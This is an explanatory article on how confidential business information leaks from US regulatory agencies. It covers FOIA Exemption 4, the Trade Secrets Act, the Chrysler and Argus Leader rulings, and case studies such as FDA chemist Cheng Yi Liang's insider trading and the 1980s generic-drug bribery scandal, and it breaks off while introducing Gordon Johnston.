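# Leaks of confidential business information from regulatory agencies

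## What do companies give regulators, and what counts as a leak?

Confidential business information (CBI) is non-public commercial or technical information that a company gives a government agency and that the law protects from release. It includes formulas, factory procedures, test data, bank records and unpublished accounts. Tax authorities and the agencies that regulate medicines, chemicals, banks and securities markets hold large amounts of it. Officials have traded on this information or passed it to firms, contractors have taken it, and intruders have stolen it. Agencies have also released it themselves, sometimes by mistake and sometimes over the objections of the submitter, the company that supplied it.

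Companies often have little choice about giving regulators confidential information. In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, Morten (2023) describes two legal powers that US agencies use to collect it. One is premarket approval, which bars a company from selling its product until the agency has reviewed the data and agreed. This applies to almost all prescription drugs, as well as to vaccines, pesticides and the design of commercial aircraft. The other is investigation. Most federal regulators can subpoena documents or send inspectors into a plant, and companies that refuse face penalties.

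Companies also give agencies information that no law requires, and agencies depend on trust to get it. Morten quotes a spokesperson for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who warned in 2020 that drug companies would volunteer less information if they could not rely on the agency to keep it confidential. He considers the problem manageable because agencies can compel companies to provide most of what they need. But a company that distrusts its regulator may still hide material from inspectors.

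### What companies hand over

The FDA uses a company's new drug application (NDA) to decide whether a medicine may go on sale. The US government's online edition of federal regulations, the eCFR, lists the required contents in *§ 314.50 Content and format of an NDA*. The company must describe how it synthesises and purifies the active substance and which controls it applies during manufacture. It must list every component it uses, including those that do not remain in the finished product, and supply a master production record (or an equally detailed account of the process) with a description of the equipment. It must also report controlled clinical trials that it abandoned, with the protocol and a brief account of the results. A competitor could use the manufacturing section to copy the product, and the trial reports to avoid repeating unsuccessful research. The company files three copies,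 one of which goes to an FDA district office, so the confidential information is held in more than one place from the start.

The federal pesticide statute requires every applicant for pesticide registration to file "the complete formula of the pesticide" with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to the copy in PolicyRisk's *Title 7 Agriculture*. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* lists a form for this, the Confidential Statement of Formula.

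In a bank examination, information flows in both directions. Examiners read the bank's internal papers, then write a report assessing the bank's condition. The bank receives the report but is not allowed to publish it.

Most securities filings are meant for the public. A company with listed shares sends its quarterly results to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and investors can read them soon afterwards. The results may be secret for only minutes or hours, but anyone who sees them in that time can buy or sell before the market reacts.

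### Whose secret is it?

In general US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Courts use a narrower definition in disputes over access to government records. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act traces this definition to a 1983 appeals court ruling, *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*. The court limited trade secrets to commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that result from innovation or substantial effort and relate directly to making goods. The amount of menthol in each brand of cigarette has met this definition, as have blueprints for a 1935 aircraft. The features and performance of airbags have not, because they concern the finished product rather than how it is made.

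CBI is a wider category than trade secrets. The FDA's rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012), defines trade secrets narrowly and commercial information broadly, as valuable data that a business uses and customarily holds in strict confidence. What counts as CBI varies by statute. For the chemical weapons rules, the eCFR's *§ 718.1 Definition* includes financial, pricing, personnel and research data, along with sales data other than shipments. A price list can therefore be CBI even though it doesn't show how a factory works.

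Confidential supervisory information is what a bank supervisor learns or writes about a bank while examining it, including the bank's ratings. Under the Federal Reserve's definition, in the eCFR's *§ 261.2 Definitions*, the status of a document can depend on who holds it. A business plan that a bank writes for its own purposes is not supervisory information in the bank's files, but the Federal Reserve's copy is. Any part of a bank's memo that would reveal the examiners' findings is supervisory information even in the bank's files.

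Material non-public information is unpublished information that would matter to an investor deciding whether to trade. Because it is defined by its effect on investors, it only partly overlaps with the other categories. For example, the results of a failed drug trial may be both CBI and material, while the formula of a minor pesticide may be a valuable trade secret but of no interest to shareholders, and so not material.

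Regulators create some of the most valuable secrets themselves. When the FDA has decided to approve a drug but has not announced it, even the applicant may not know. The exemption for business secrets in US disclosure law covers information "obtained from a person", and the Department of Justice explains that courts do not treat information the government generates as meeting that description. In a 2021 case about oil refineries that had asked the EPA for exemptions, the court accepted that a refinery's status as an applicant came from the refinery, but it did not extend this to the result of the application. The distinction is less clear when an agency's document merely summarises or recalculates a company's data, and courts have often protected such documents.

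### FOIA and the meaning of "confidential"

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 opens the records of US federal agencies to anyone who asks, subject to a list of exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person. Exemption 8 covers bank examination reports, and the Federal Reserve's rules in the eCFR repeat it. Margaret Kwoka, reviewing Morten's article in the online legal journal Jotwell, notes that an exemption permits an agency to withhold a record but does not oblige it to. That obligation comes from other laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes unauthorised disclosure by federal staff a crime.

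FOIA does not define "confidential". In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a federal appeals court held that information was confidential only if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause "substantial harm" to the submitter's competitive position. Other courts adopted versions of this test, and it lasted 45 years.

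The case that ended the substantial-harm test began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each store had taken in food stamps in fiscal years 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the sales. At trial, its witnesses explained that retailers use estimates of rivals' sales to choose sites and plan strategy, and that real figures would make those estimates much more accurate. The judge agreed that release could do some competitive harm but was not persuaded that the harm would be substantial, and ordered disclosure. The department declined to appeal but alerted the retailers, and their trade association, the Food Marketing Institute, took over the case.

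In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the harm test because it found no basis for the test in the statute's words. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Court, gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. He held that commercial information qualifies at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The vote was 6–3 (SCOTUSblog, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*). The three justices who dissented in part would have kept a requirement of some genuine harm.

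The ruling made it easier for agencies to withhold business records, but it left open whether the government must have assured the company that it would keep them confidential. The retailers had such an assurance, so Gorsuch did not need to decide. Lower courts have since divided. In cases collected by the Department of Justice, mostly up to the end of 2022, some judges treat a missing assurance as one factor among several, while others assume that the company needs one, though it may be implied. Several have held that a company loses its claim if the agency said in advance that it would publish the information. This matters to any company that hands over secrets without a written promise, as an AI developer might when it gives an agency confidential material about the most capable models.

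Harm is partly relevant again because of a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which tells agencies to withhold a record only if they can foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The federal appeals court in New York reads this as commercial or financial harm to the submitter. A federal trial court in California has held instead that the loss of privacy is enough.

### The submitter's chance to object

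Under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in June 1987, a company can mark information as confidential when submitting it to an agency (Reagan Library, 1987). If someone later requests the records and the agency concludes that it may have to disclose them, it must notify the company and allow it a reasonable time to object. If the agency overrules the objections, it must explain why in writing a reasonable number of days before releasing the records.

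Companies can have little time to object. The 2012 edition of the FDA's rule gave a submitter five working days. If the agency rejected the objections, it would release the records five working days after the company received that decision, unless a court intervened. Confidentiality designations expired after ten years. A company can try to stop a release by bringing a reverse-FOIA suit, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* in 1979.

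The order excuses agencies from giving notice in several situations, such as when another law requires disclosure, and it creates no right that a company can enforce against the government. Its definition of confidential commercial information still rests on "substantial competitive harm", the phrase the Supreme Court later removed from Exemption 4. More basically, notice helps only when the agency knows it is about to release something.

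Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union binds members of the EU institutions, officials and other staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. This duty covers, in particular, information about companies, their business relations and their costs.

### How information gets out

Information can leave an agency by six main routes:

- An official trades on it. The official buys or sells shares, or tips off someone who does, before an announcement. The information itself may never become public.
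- An official passes it to a firm. The recipient may be a competitor, or a company that the same agency regulates and that would like to know what its supervisors think.
- A contractor takes it. Agencies routinely share files with outside firms. The pesticide statute, as the EPA explains, lets the agency give CBI to contractors who help with its work. They must protect it to the same extent as EPA staff, and the agency notifies submitters beforehand, usually through a general notice in the *Federal Register*.
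- The agency publishes it by mistake. In *Myers v. Williams*, a 1993 case in Oregon, an agency had wrongly released a secret chemical formula in answer to a FOIA request. The court could only order the recipient, for the time being, not to spread it further.
- An intruder steals it, usually by breaking into a computer system.
- The agency discloses it on purpose, and the submitter objects.

Deliberate disclosure fits the word "leak" least well, because the agency may have the right to do it. Morten gives the example of the Winthrop Chemical Company, whose antibiotic sulfathiazole was found in 1941 to be dangerously contaminated. Winthrop tried to keep its manufacturing process secret, but the FDA described it in a press release, including the fact that tablet machines for two different drugs stood side by side. In 2016 the agency that inspects US medical laboratories published a report on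 Theranos, a blood-testing company, despite the company's claim of trade secrecy. The report described faults in Theranos's secret testing device, and soon after, the company voided or corrected tens of thousands of test results.

Sources disagree about how far this power reaches. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, stated in 2020 that federal law generally prohibits agencies from disclosing trade secrets. Morten disagrees, arguing that most major regulators can authorise disclosure through their own rules, although he accepts that Congress has barred the Federal Trade Commission from doing so. An authorised disclosure may do the submitter about as much commercial damage as a leak, but an official who acts with authority commits no crime, and any remedy has to come from the government.

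### What nobody can count

The known leaks are those that somebody detected and then disclosed, through a prosecution, a lawsuit, an auditor's report or a public statement, so they are probably not representative of all leaks. Share trading leaves brokerage records that investigators can compare with the dates of announcements. An official who describes a formula to a competitor in conversation may leave no trace, and an agency that discovers a theft may prefer to say little about it. Insider trading may therefore be more common among known leaks than among leaks in general.

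There is also no general count of confidential submissions to compare with the known leaks. Counting applications would not be enough, because a single drug application contains many separate secrets and a large bank sends papers to its supervisor year after year. Without a total, nobody can calculate a leak rate. An agency with few known leaks may have good security or may be poor at detecting leaks.

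## What does the US Trade Secrets Act punish, and how often is it used?

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, is the general US criminal law against federal officials who reveal business information without authority. It began in 1864 as a tax law that forbade revenue officers to disclose certain business information. Those officers could then enter any business to look for taxable property and examine its accounts. The Supreme Court traced this history in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Members of Congress worried mainly about careless or corrupt agents in the field. In 1894 Senator Aldrich objected to leaving taxpayers' information to "the tender mercies of poorly paid revenue agents". In 1948 Congress merged the revenue law with two others, which covered the Tariff Commission and the Commerce Department. The combined law applies across the federal government.

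### Who can break it, and with what information

The Trade Secrets Act, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers officers and employees of the United States and its departments and agencies. It also covers some people who may not be federal employees: anyone acting on behalf of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, agents of the Justice Department in antitrust investigations, and employees of private organisations assigned to an agency under the civil service laws. Congress added these groups one at a time between 1980 and 2002.

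Most contractors belong to none of these groups. If an agency hires a consulting firm to review a company's file and one of the consultants passes it to a competitor, the text of the Act does not cover that consultant. Because Congress has added outsiders group by group, it is hard to argue that "employee" already includes them. Other laws may apply. For example, Charles Littlejohn, a consultant at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), received five years in prison for disclosing tax returns, according to the Department of Justice's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*.

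The Act may not cover someone who learns a secret in government and reveals it only after leaving, because it applies to a person "being an officer or employee".

The Act covers more information than its name suggests. Besides trade secrets, it covers a firm's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" and the amount or source of anyone's income, profits, losses or spending. It applies whether the official learned the information from a company filing, from an inspection or otherwise in the course of work. The Act also lists the "identity" of any person, which may explain why prosecutors have used it against officials who leaked personal details but no business secrets.

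The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime to disclose confidential business information, so prosecutors need a different law to charge an official who buys shares because of an unpublished drug decision but tells nobody about it.

An official who violates the Trade Secrets Act faces a fine, up to one year in prison, or both, and "shall be removed from office or employment". The fine could not exceed $1,000 until 1996 and now follows the general rules in the federal criminal code. The one-year maximum is low compared with others in the same chapter of the code. An official who leaks unpublished government crop information that could move prices, or who trades on it, faces up to ten years. An official who administers crop insurance and speculates in the insured crops faces up to two years.

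### The employee must know that disclosure is forbidden

The Act does not mention the employee's state of mind. Read literally, it could criminalize an official's mention of a harmless fact about how a company operates. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, addressed this problem in *United States v. Wallington* (1989).

Wallace Wallington, a US Customs Service employee, used a confidential law-enforcement database to get information for a friend, according to Nextgov's *What is the Trade Secrets Act?*, a mid-1990s column by the government-contracts lawyer Carl Peckinpaugh. Judge Garwood noted in the court's opinion that Wallington appealed his conviction solely on the ground that the statute was unconstitutional on its face. Wallington argued that it covered too much.

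The court upheld the conviction by reading the statute narrowly. It held that the information must be confidential, at least in the sense that the agency's official policy is not to release it, and that the employee must know it should not be disclosed. The Department of Justice's archived guidance for prosecutors, *Protection Of Government Property*, draws three elements from the ruling. The government must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, disclosed confidential information, and knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure.

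This requirement protects an employee who publishes a formula by mistake. It probably also makes a deliberate leak harder to prove if the file wasn't marked confidential, because the employee can claim to have thought it was public. Agencies can make that defence less plausible by marking files and training staff.

### What a company can do in court

*Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* began with a request for employment records. Chrysler held government contracts, so it had to report on its equal-opportunity efforts. In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency told the company that third parties had made a FOIA request for the affirmative-action plan of its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware, and for an investigation report on the plant. Chrysler objected, but the agency decided that it had to release both documents and gave the company five days' warning. On the day of the planned release, Chrysler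 sued and obtained a temporary order blocking it. The disputed material included "manning tables", which list a plant's job titles and the number of people in each.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Chrysler could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself. The Act creates a crime for the government to prosecute and gives companies no right to enforce it. But the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets anyone harmed by an agency's action ask a court to review it. If a planned release would violate the Trade Secrets Act, the court can treat it as unlawful and block it, provided the company learns of the release in time to sue.

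The Court rejected the government's argument that the Act was essentially an "antileak" law, aimed at individual employees, and did not bind the heads of agencies. On that reading, anything an agency head approved would be "authorized by law", whether or not Congress had given the agency power to do it. Two of the laws that Congress merged in 1948 had also expressly covered senior officials.

Peckinpaugh reported that most courts treated the Act as covering the same information as FOIA's exemption for business secrets. If material falls outside the exemption, FOIA requires the agency to release it and can supply the legal authority for doing so. If the exemption applies, the Act generally forbids release unless some other law permits it. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Washington suggested that the exemption might have become broader than the Act. The Supreme Court widened the exemption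 again in the *Argus Leader* case of 2019, so there may now be more information that an agency can withhold but could also release without committing a crime.

### How a regulation can make disclosure lawful

The Act forbids only disclosure "not authorized by law". A statute can authorize disclosure directly. Chrysler's case raised the harder question of whether an agency can authorize its own disclosures by regulation, since Labor Department rules provided for the release of such reports.

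The Court held that a regulation can be enough if it has the force of law, and set conditions for this:

- The regulation must be a substantive rule, which affects people's rights and obligations, and not merely a statement of policy or internal procedure.
- It must rest on power that Congress gave the agency. Congress need not have mentioned disclosure specifically, but a court must be able to conclude reasonably that the grant of power contemplated the rule.
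- The agency must have followed the required procedure, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

The Court held that the Labor Department's rules could not authorise the release. The laws that might have supported them dealt with matters such as discrimination and government purchasing, and the Court found no sign that Congress had been thinking about releasing business secrets when it passed them. The department had also issued the rules without the required notice and comment, and it could not rely on the "housekeeping" statute, which lets department heads manage their own records. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the Act protected information in the documents. On remand, in *Chrysler Corp. v. Schlesinger* (1979), the Third Circuit accepted that the Act applied to the agencies and that their rules did not authorise the release.

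Morten bases much of his case for disclosure on this part of the ruling. He argues that the Act mainly imposes a procedural requirement, which an agency can meet by issuing a suitable regulation if its own statute allows disclosure. He cites *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan*, a 1987 decision in which an appeals court described the Act's purpose as preventing "casual or thoughtless divulgence". On this reading, Congress wanted the person deciding on disclosure to have the power to make binding rules and to hear from those affected first.

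Several agencies have claimed authority to disclose confidential business information. A 1978 EPA rule lets the agency reveal pesticide formulas at public hearings and give doctors and pharmacists information they need for their work. In a rule that took effect in 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Institutes of Health required companies to post results from clinical trials of unapproved drugs on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. When companies objected that this would violate the Trade Secrets Act, the agencies replied that Congress had authorised the disclosure in a 2007 law.

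These examples provide only limited support for Morten's argument. He believes the EPA has never used its rule to give pesticide data directly to the public, which would explain why nobody seems to have challenged the rule. The FDA proposed in 2001 to publish safety data on gene therapies, relying on its general power to make regulations, but it withdrew the proposal, so no court ruled on it. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court refused to infer a power to disclose information merely from a power to collect it. An agency with a specific mandate to publish, as in the clinical trials law, has a much stronger legal basis for doing so than one with only a general power to make rules.

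Some agencies cannot use this route because their own statutes forbid disclosure. Besides the Federal Trade Commission, Morten lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which may not disclose trade secrets. The FDA may not disclose secret manufacturing processes or, in general, trade secrets that medical device makers submit.

Morten found only one case since *Chrysler* in which a court relied on the Act to stop an agency from disclosing a company's secrets on its own initiative. The Navy held drawings from a supplier, Dowty Decoto, for a part used to launch fighter planes from aircraft carriers. More than a decade after receiving them, it proposed to show them to other firms so that they could bid for the work. In 1989 an appeals court held that the Navy's regulations did not authorise this. Courts have blocked releases more often when outsiders requested the records under FOIA.

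### Who has been prosecuted?

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, compiles figures on federal prosecutions. As of August 2026, its page on the Act, which the U.S. Code titles *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, listed two prosecutions for the fiscal year ending that September. It gave no conviction figures. One incomplete year cannot establish a trend, but Peckinpaugh described prosecutions as rare some thirty years earlier.

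The identifiable cases have little to do with trade secrets. Wallington searched a law-enforcement database. In October 2024 Dameshia Cooper, a pretrial services officer in Washington, D.C., pleaded guilty to disclosing confidential information, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency Employee Pleads Guilty to Leaking* (2024). In late 2022 she had several times looked up a defendant her agency was supervising before trial, and had given the defendant's name, photograph and home address to a rival gang member with whom she was in a relationship.

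Daniel Chaves, who worked with a Homeland Security task force, pleaded guilty to a similar offence, probably under the same Act. He had told an employee of the border agency about an investigation into a Border Patrol agent. Neavling reports in *Ex-HSI Task Force Agent Sentenced for Leaking Information about Investigation* that he received one year of unsupervised probation. His lawyer said he had no bad intent and that the recipient did not appear to be involved in the investigation.

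After *Chrysler*, it was unclear whether an employee who released business information in response to a FOIA request could be committing a crime. Under archived Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should not use the Trade Secrets Act against an employee who made a good-faith effort to comply with FOIA. They may still bring charges under other laws, such as those on theft or unauthorised possession of government information. The policy is sensible, since misjudging a FOIA exemption is quite different from selling a formula. But FOIA requests are a common reason for agencies to consider releasing company files, so the policy makes the Act unlikely to be used against many disclosures of real business information.

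Morten wrote in 2023 that imprisonment and dismissal under the Act "have apparently never been applied". Wallington's and Cooper's cases don't settle whether he is right. Wallington's appeal was about whether the statute was valid, not about his sentence. The Justice Department announced Cooper's plea before the judge sentenced her, and said only that she faced up to a year in prison. Chaves's probation is consistent with Morten's claim, if Chaves was convicted under the Act.

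The department stated that Cooper's conviction required her removal, but she had already left her job in February 2024, eight months before her plea. Other employees may also resign, or lose their jobs through ordinary discipline, before a court convicts them, so the removal clause could go unused even if leaking usually ends a career. Morten is right to say "apparently", because nobody has published a full list of convictions and sentences.

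### What prosecutors can use instead

A count of Trade Secrets Act cases leaves out officials charged under other laws. Michael Cohn, an SEC examiner, left in 2018 for GPB Capital Holdings, an investment firm that the SEC was investigating. In 2019 prosecutors charged him with obstruction of justice, unauthorised computer access and unauthorised disclosure of confidential information. He faced up to 26 years in prison, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-SEC Staffer Charged With Stealing Information to Get Private Equity Job* (2019).

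AltsWire reported that prosecutors later dropped these charges in return for a guilty plea to misdemeanour theft of government property. A count of cases by statute would therefore list this one as theft. Cohn received nine months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-GPB executive gets 9-month sentence* (2021). His lawyer maintained that he had never shared confidential SEC information with the firm.

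The main alternatives differ in the information they cover and in whom they can reach.

| Statute | Information covered | Difference from the Trade Secrets Act |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 641 (theft of government property) | Government property, which prosecutors have taken to include confidential information | Treats the leak as theft, which raises the question of whether information is property |
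| 18 U.S.C. 1906 (bank examinations) | Names of a bank's borrowers and the collateral for its loans | Covers private as well as public examiners, and GAO staff with access; same one-year maximum, but no removal clause |
| 21 U.S.C. 331(j) (food and drug law) | Manufacturing processes that are trade secrets | Limited to one kind of secret, obtained under the food and drug law |
| Criminal provisions of the toxic-substances and pesticide laws | Confidential information that companies file with the EPA under those laws | Written for particular filings; the pesticide law also requires contractors to protect CBI |
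| 26 U.S.C. 7213 (tax law) | Tax returns and the information in them | Reaches contractors and allows heavier sentences: Littlejohn received five years |

The text of the bank examination statute mentions borrowers' names and loan collateral but not a bank's rating or the examiners' opinion of its management, which would interest a competitor or an investor more. To prosecute an examiner who leaked either of those, the government would have to use the Trade Secrets Act or the theft statute.

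### Does the Act deter leaks, or do prosecutors neglect it?

A low number of prosecutions could mean that officials obey the law or that nobody enforces it. There is good evidence that the Act makes agencies cautious. Peckinpaugh advised that mentioning it was an effective way to get the attention of employees considering releasing a company's data. The law blog Written Description (2022) reviewed Morten's article before publication and found his argument "ultimately compelling", though it noted that the prevailing view was still against him. If he is right, officials are withholding information they could lawfully publish, partly because they fear the Act.

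This evidence concerns officials who are trying to follow the rules and ask a lawyer before releasing a document. An official who secretly passes a formula to a competitor already knows it is wrong, and is more likely to consider the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, prosecutions are few, and in one case that was probably brought under the Act, the sentence was probation. These penalties are unlikely to deter someone who expects a large payment or a well-paid job.

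The low maximum sentence may also lead prosecutors to choose other charges. The Trade Secrets Act adds little when an official's conduct also violates a law with a longer sentence, such as one on obstruction or tax disclosure. The Act may therefore seem neglected partly because officials are punished under other laws. Those other charges do not always carry longer sentences, however. Cohn pleaded guilty to a theft charge that also carried a maximum of one year in prison.

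For deliberate leaks of trade secrets, weak enforcement seems the better of the two explanations, though the evidence is thin. Wallington, Cooper and Chaves all disclosed information about people, not company secrets. A stronger test would count the suspected leaks that agencies' inspectors general (their independent auditors and investigators) refer to prosecutors, and how many the prosecutors decline. Few referrals would suggest that leaks are rare or that agencies fail to detect them, while many referrals with few charges under any statute would suggest that prosecutors' decisions explain the lack of cases.

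## What happened to officials who traded on companies' confidential information?

Officials who trade on companies' secrets risk much heavier penalties than those who only disclose them. US prosecutors usually charge insider trading as securities fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. In the best-documented case, Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, traded on the agency's unpublished drug decisions for nearly five years.

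### The chemist who read pending drug decisions

Liang worked in the FDA's drug centre, which tracked applications in a password-protected database called DARRTS. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2011), the document that charged him, the database held study results, confidential correspondence with drug companies and internal memos. Companies usually announce the FDA's deadline for deciding on a new drug, so investors know roughly when to expect the news, but Liang could also see whether the agency was likely to approve the drug.

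He typically started trading two or three weeks before the due date, according to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2011). He chose small companies with drugs in development, whose share prices could move sharply on a single decision. He bought shares when an application looked likely to succeed, and when it looked likely to fail he usually sold short, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. He used eight brokerage accounts in the names of six other people, including his son and his parents, who were in their eighties and lived in China.

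Liang traded, for example, in Clinical Data, the maker of the antidepressant Viibryd. The FDA's decision on the drug was due on 22 January 2011. On the morning of 6 January, Liang bought 16,000 shares through accounts he controlled, and over the next two weeks he repeatedly looked up the drug in DARRTS. On 18 January he sold the accounts' only other holding, in Citigroup, and began putting most of the proceeds into Clinical Data. That afternoon he opened a memo, written the same day, that judged the drug effective and acceptably safe. Within minutes, the accounts bought another 4,875 shares, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information*.

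By 21 January he had paid $727,344 for 47,475 shares, or about $15.32 each. The FDA announced the approval that Friday evening. The share price, which had closed at $15.03, closed at $25.17 on Monday. Liang sold everything that day in less than 15 minutes and made $384,300, a return of about 53% in 18 days. (The criminal charges give slightly lower figures.)

The SEC's *Tracking the Trades* (2011) lists his trades before 28 FDA announcements, with total profits and avoided losses of $3,776,152. His gains ranged from $1,324 to $1,040,809, and the largest came from the May 2009 approval of a drug made by Vanda Pharmaceuticals. In March 2010 he finished buying shares in Somaxon, which made an insomnia drug, 12 minutes before the company announced the drug's approval. He sold them within the hour for a profit of $119,643.

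### How investigators caught Liang

The accounts did little to hide Liang's involvement. Several listed his home address or telephone number, and he tended to log in to one after another from the same internet connection. Most of the money withdrawn from them went to bank accounts in his name. In its first complaint, the SEC (2011) traced cheques worth at least $1.2 million to Liang, his wife or their credit card companies, and almost $65,000 to car dealers.

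The SEC investigated the trading and referred it to the Justice Department. On 6 January 2011 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, installed software on Liang's work computer that captured images of his screen. Liang began buying shares in Clinical Data the same day, so investigators almost certainly suspected him before that trade. Agents arrested him on 29 March. The SEC alleged that he logged in to his father's account eight days later and sold 1,700 shares in another drug company, XenoPort, for a profit of $285. XenoPort announced its drug's approval that evening.

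The case against Liang rested on his duty to the FDA, because he did not work for the drug companies. Federal ethics rules forbid employees to trade on non-public information, and he broke his duty by doing so for his own profit. Prosecutors did not need to show that he had disclosed anything.

In October 2011 Liang pleaded guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of making false statements. The second count concerned the annual financial disclosure form he filed in February 2010, which omitted his trading in Vanda. Prosecutors had also charged his son but later dismissed those charges, according to BioSpace's *Former FDA Chemist Gets 5 Years for Insider Trading*.

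In March 2012, Judge Deborah Chasanow sentenced Liang to five years in prison and three years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines suggested 57 to 71 months, and the government had asked for a term near the top of that range, as BioSpace's *FDA Chemist Gets Five Years in Prison for Insider Trading* reported.

Liang also had to forfeit $3.7 million to the United States, rather than to the drug companies or the investors who had traded against him. By the day of sentencing, the government had recovered just over $1 million from nine bank and brokerage accounts and was still pursuing a house and a condominium, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012). In the civil case, the SEC (2011) agreed to count the forfeiture as repayment of his profits. Gaffney's *FDA Debars Former CDER Employee for Participation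 in Insider Trading Scheme* (2013) reports that the FDA debarred him from the drug industry in March 2013.

### Did the FDA tighten its controls?

The FDA already barred employees in jobs like Liang's from owning shares in companies that made at least 10% of their sales from FDA-regulated products, and the ban extended to their spouses and young children. These employees also had to report their investments and larger trades every year. A related rule, published by FindLaw, gives new employees 30 days to declare any prohibited holdings.

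These controls depended on employees telling the truth, and Liang left his illicit trading off the form every year. Checking his forms against brokerage accounts in his own name would not have exposed him, because he traded in other people's names.

Records of who opened which file could have been a better safeguard. According to the SEC, Liang looked up XenoPort's drug at least 52 times between 6 January 2011, the day the inspector general installed the monitoring software, and 24 March 2011. For trades in 2006 and 2010, the SEC alleged only "upon information and belief" that Liang had looked at confidential information. So the detailed evidence probably came from the monitoring software, and the FDA's own logs for earlier years may have been incomplete or hard to use.

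There is little public evidence that the FDA changed how it logs access because of Liang. In 2014 its chief operating officer, Walter Harris, testified to a House committee about monitoring employees' use of its computer systems. But the statement quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes only the existing duty to keep company information confidential.

The U.S. Office of Government Ethics reviewed the FDA's ethics programme in August and September 2016, including its financial disclosure system and its rules on prohibited shareholdings. The office's *Ethics Program Review Follow-Up Report* marks some of the resulting recommendations as closed, including one on secure storage for science advisers' disclosure forms. Such a review can show whether an agency collects and handles its forms properly, but it would probably not find an employee who trades through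 his mother's account.

### Did bribed reviewers sell competitors' files?

The FDA had faced a larger scandal in the late 1980s over generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name medicines. In late 1987, some manufacturers noticed that the agency was approving certain competitors' applications unusually fast. The FDA would not investigate without proof, so one company hired a private investigator. According to an account published by Lachman Consultants (2014), he took an FDA employee's rubbish on collection nights, searched it and put it back. The account's writer had been the generics office's contact for the later congressional inquiry.

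The rubbish led to a much wider investigation. At a hearing in July 1989, Representative John Dingell said that seven of 30 chemists and consumer officers in the generics division had taken illegal payments or accepted offers of them. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported his figures in *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*.

Companies mainly paid for faster reviews. A report by the department's inspector general found that the FDA could favour a company by giving its application to a fast chemist and punish a competitor by giving that company's application to a slow one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA's Generic-Drug Reviews Criticized*.

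At least one official also sold access to competitors' files. Jan Sturm, a consumer safety officer, gathered information for Raju Vegesna, the president of American Therapeutics, on the formulations and analytical methods of 25 brand-name drugs that were coming off patent. Pink Sheet's *Generic Probe*, citing prosecutors' evidence, reported that Vegesna agreed to pay $10,000 at first and another $30,000 to $40,000 if the files proved useful. He later said they weren't useful and paid only the $10,000, or $400 per drug.

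Sturm had earlier helped with American Therapeutics' application for an antidepressant, and Vegesna gave him $20,000 after the FDA approved it, twice as much as for the information on 25 drugs. According to the Lachman account, an FDA employee sold confidential formulation information to other firms. That employee may have been Sturm, although the account implies more than one buyer. On this evidence, officials sold files as a sideline to selling faster approvals. But investigators were tracing bribes, so they would have had more trouble finding a company that saw a rival's file without paying.

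Sturm pleaded guilty in March 1990 to one count of receiving an illegal gratuity. A tally of disclosure offences would omit this case, as it would that of Michael Cohn, who pleaded guilty to theft.

The punishments were light. Four former FDA employees who admitted taking illegal gratuities received work release instead of jail time, which let them keep working while serving their sentences, according to Pink Sheet. Pink Sheet's *Former FDA Chemist Chang Gets One-Year Work Release* reported that Charles Chang, a supervisory chemist who had taken over $78,000, received one year of work release, a $10,000 fine, three years of probation and 1,000 hours of community service. In 1994 the FDA permanently barred another chemist, David Brancato, from working for drug companies. It lifted the ban in 2015 because he had helped investigators, according to Retraction Watch's *Former FDA chemist who admitted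 taking bribe wins back right to work* (2015).

### The former official with friends at the FDA

Gordon Johnston helped the FDA's generics office carry out reforms after the scandal and became its deputy director. He left in 1999 and later represented generic drug makers at their trade association. From about 2005 he also secretly worked as a paid consultant to Sanjay Valvani, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund Visium Asset Management.

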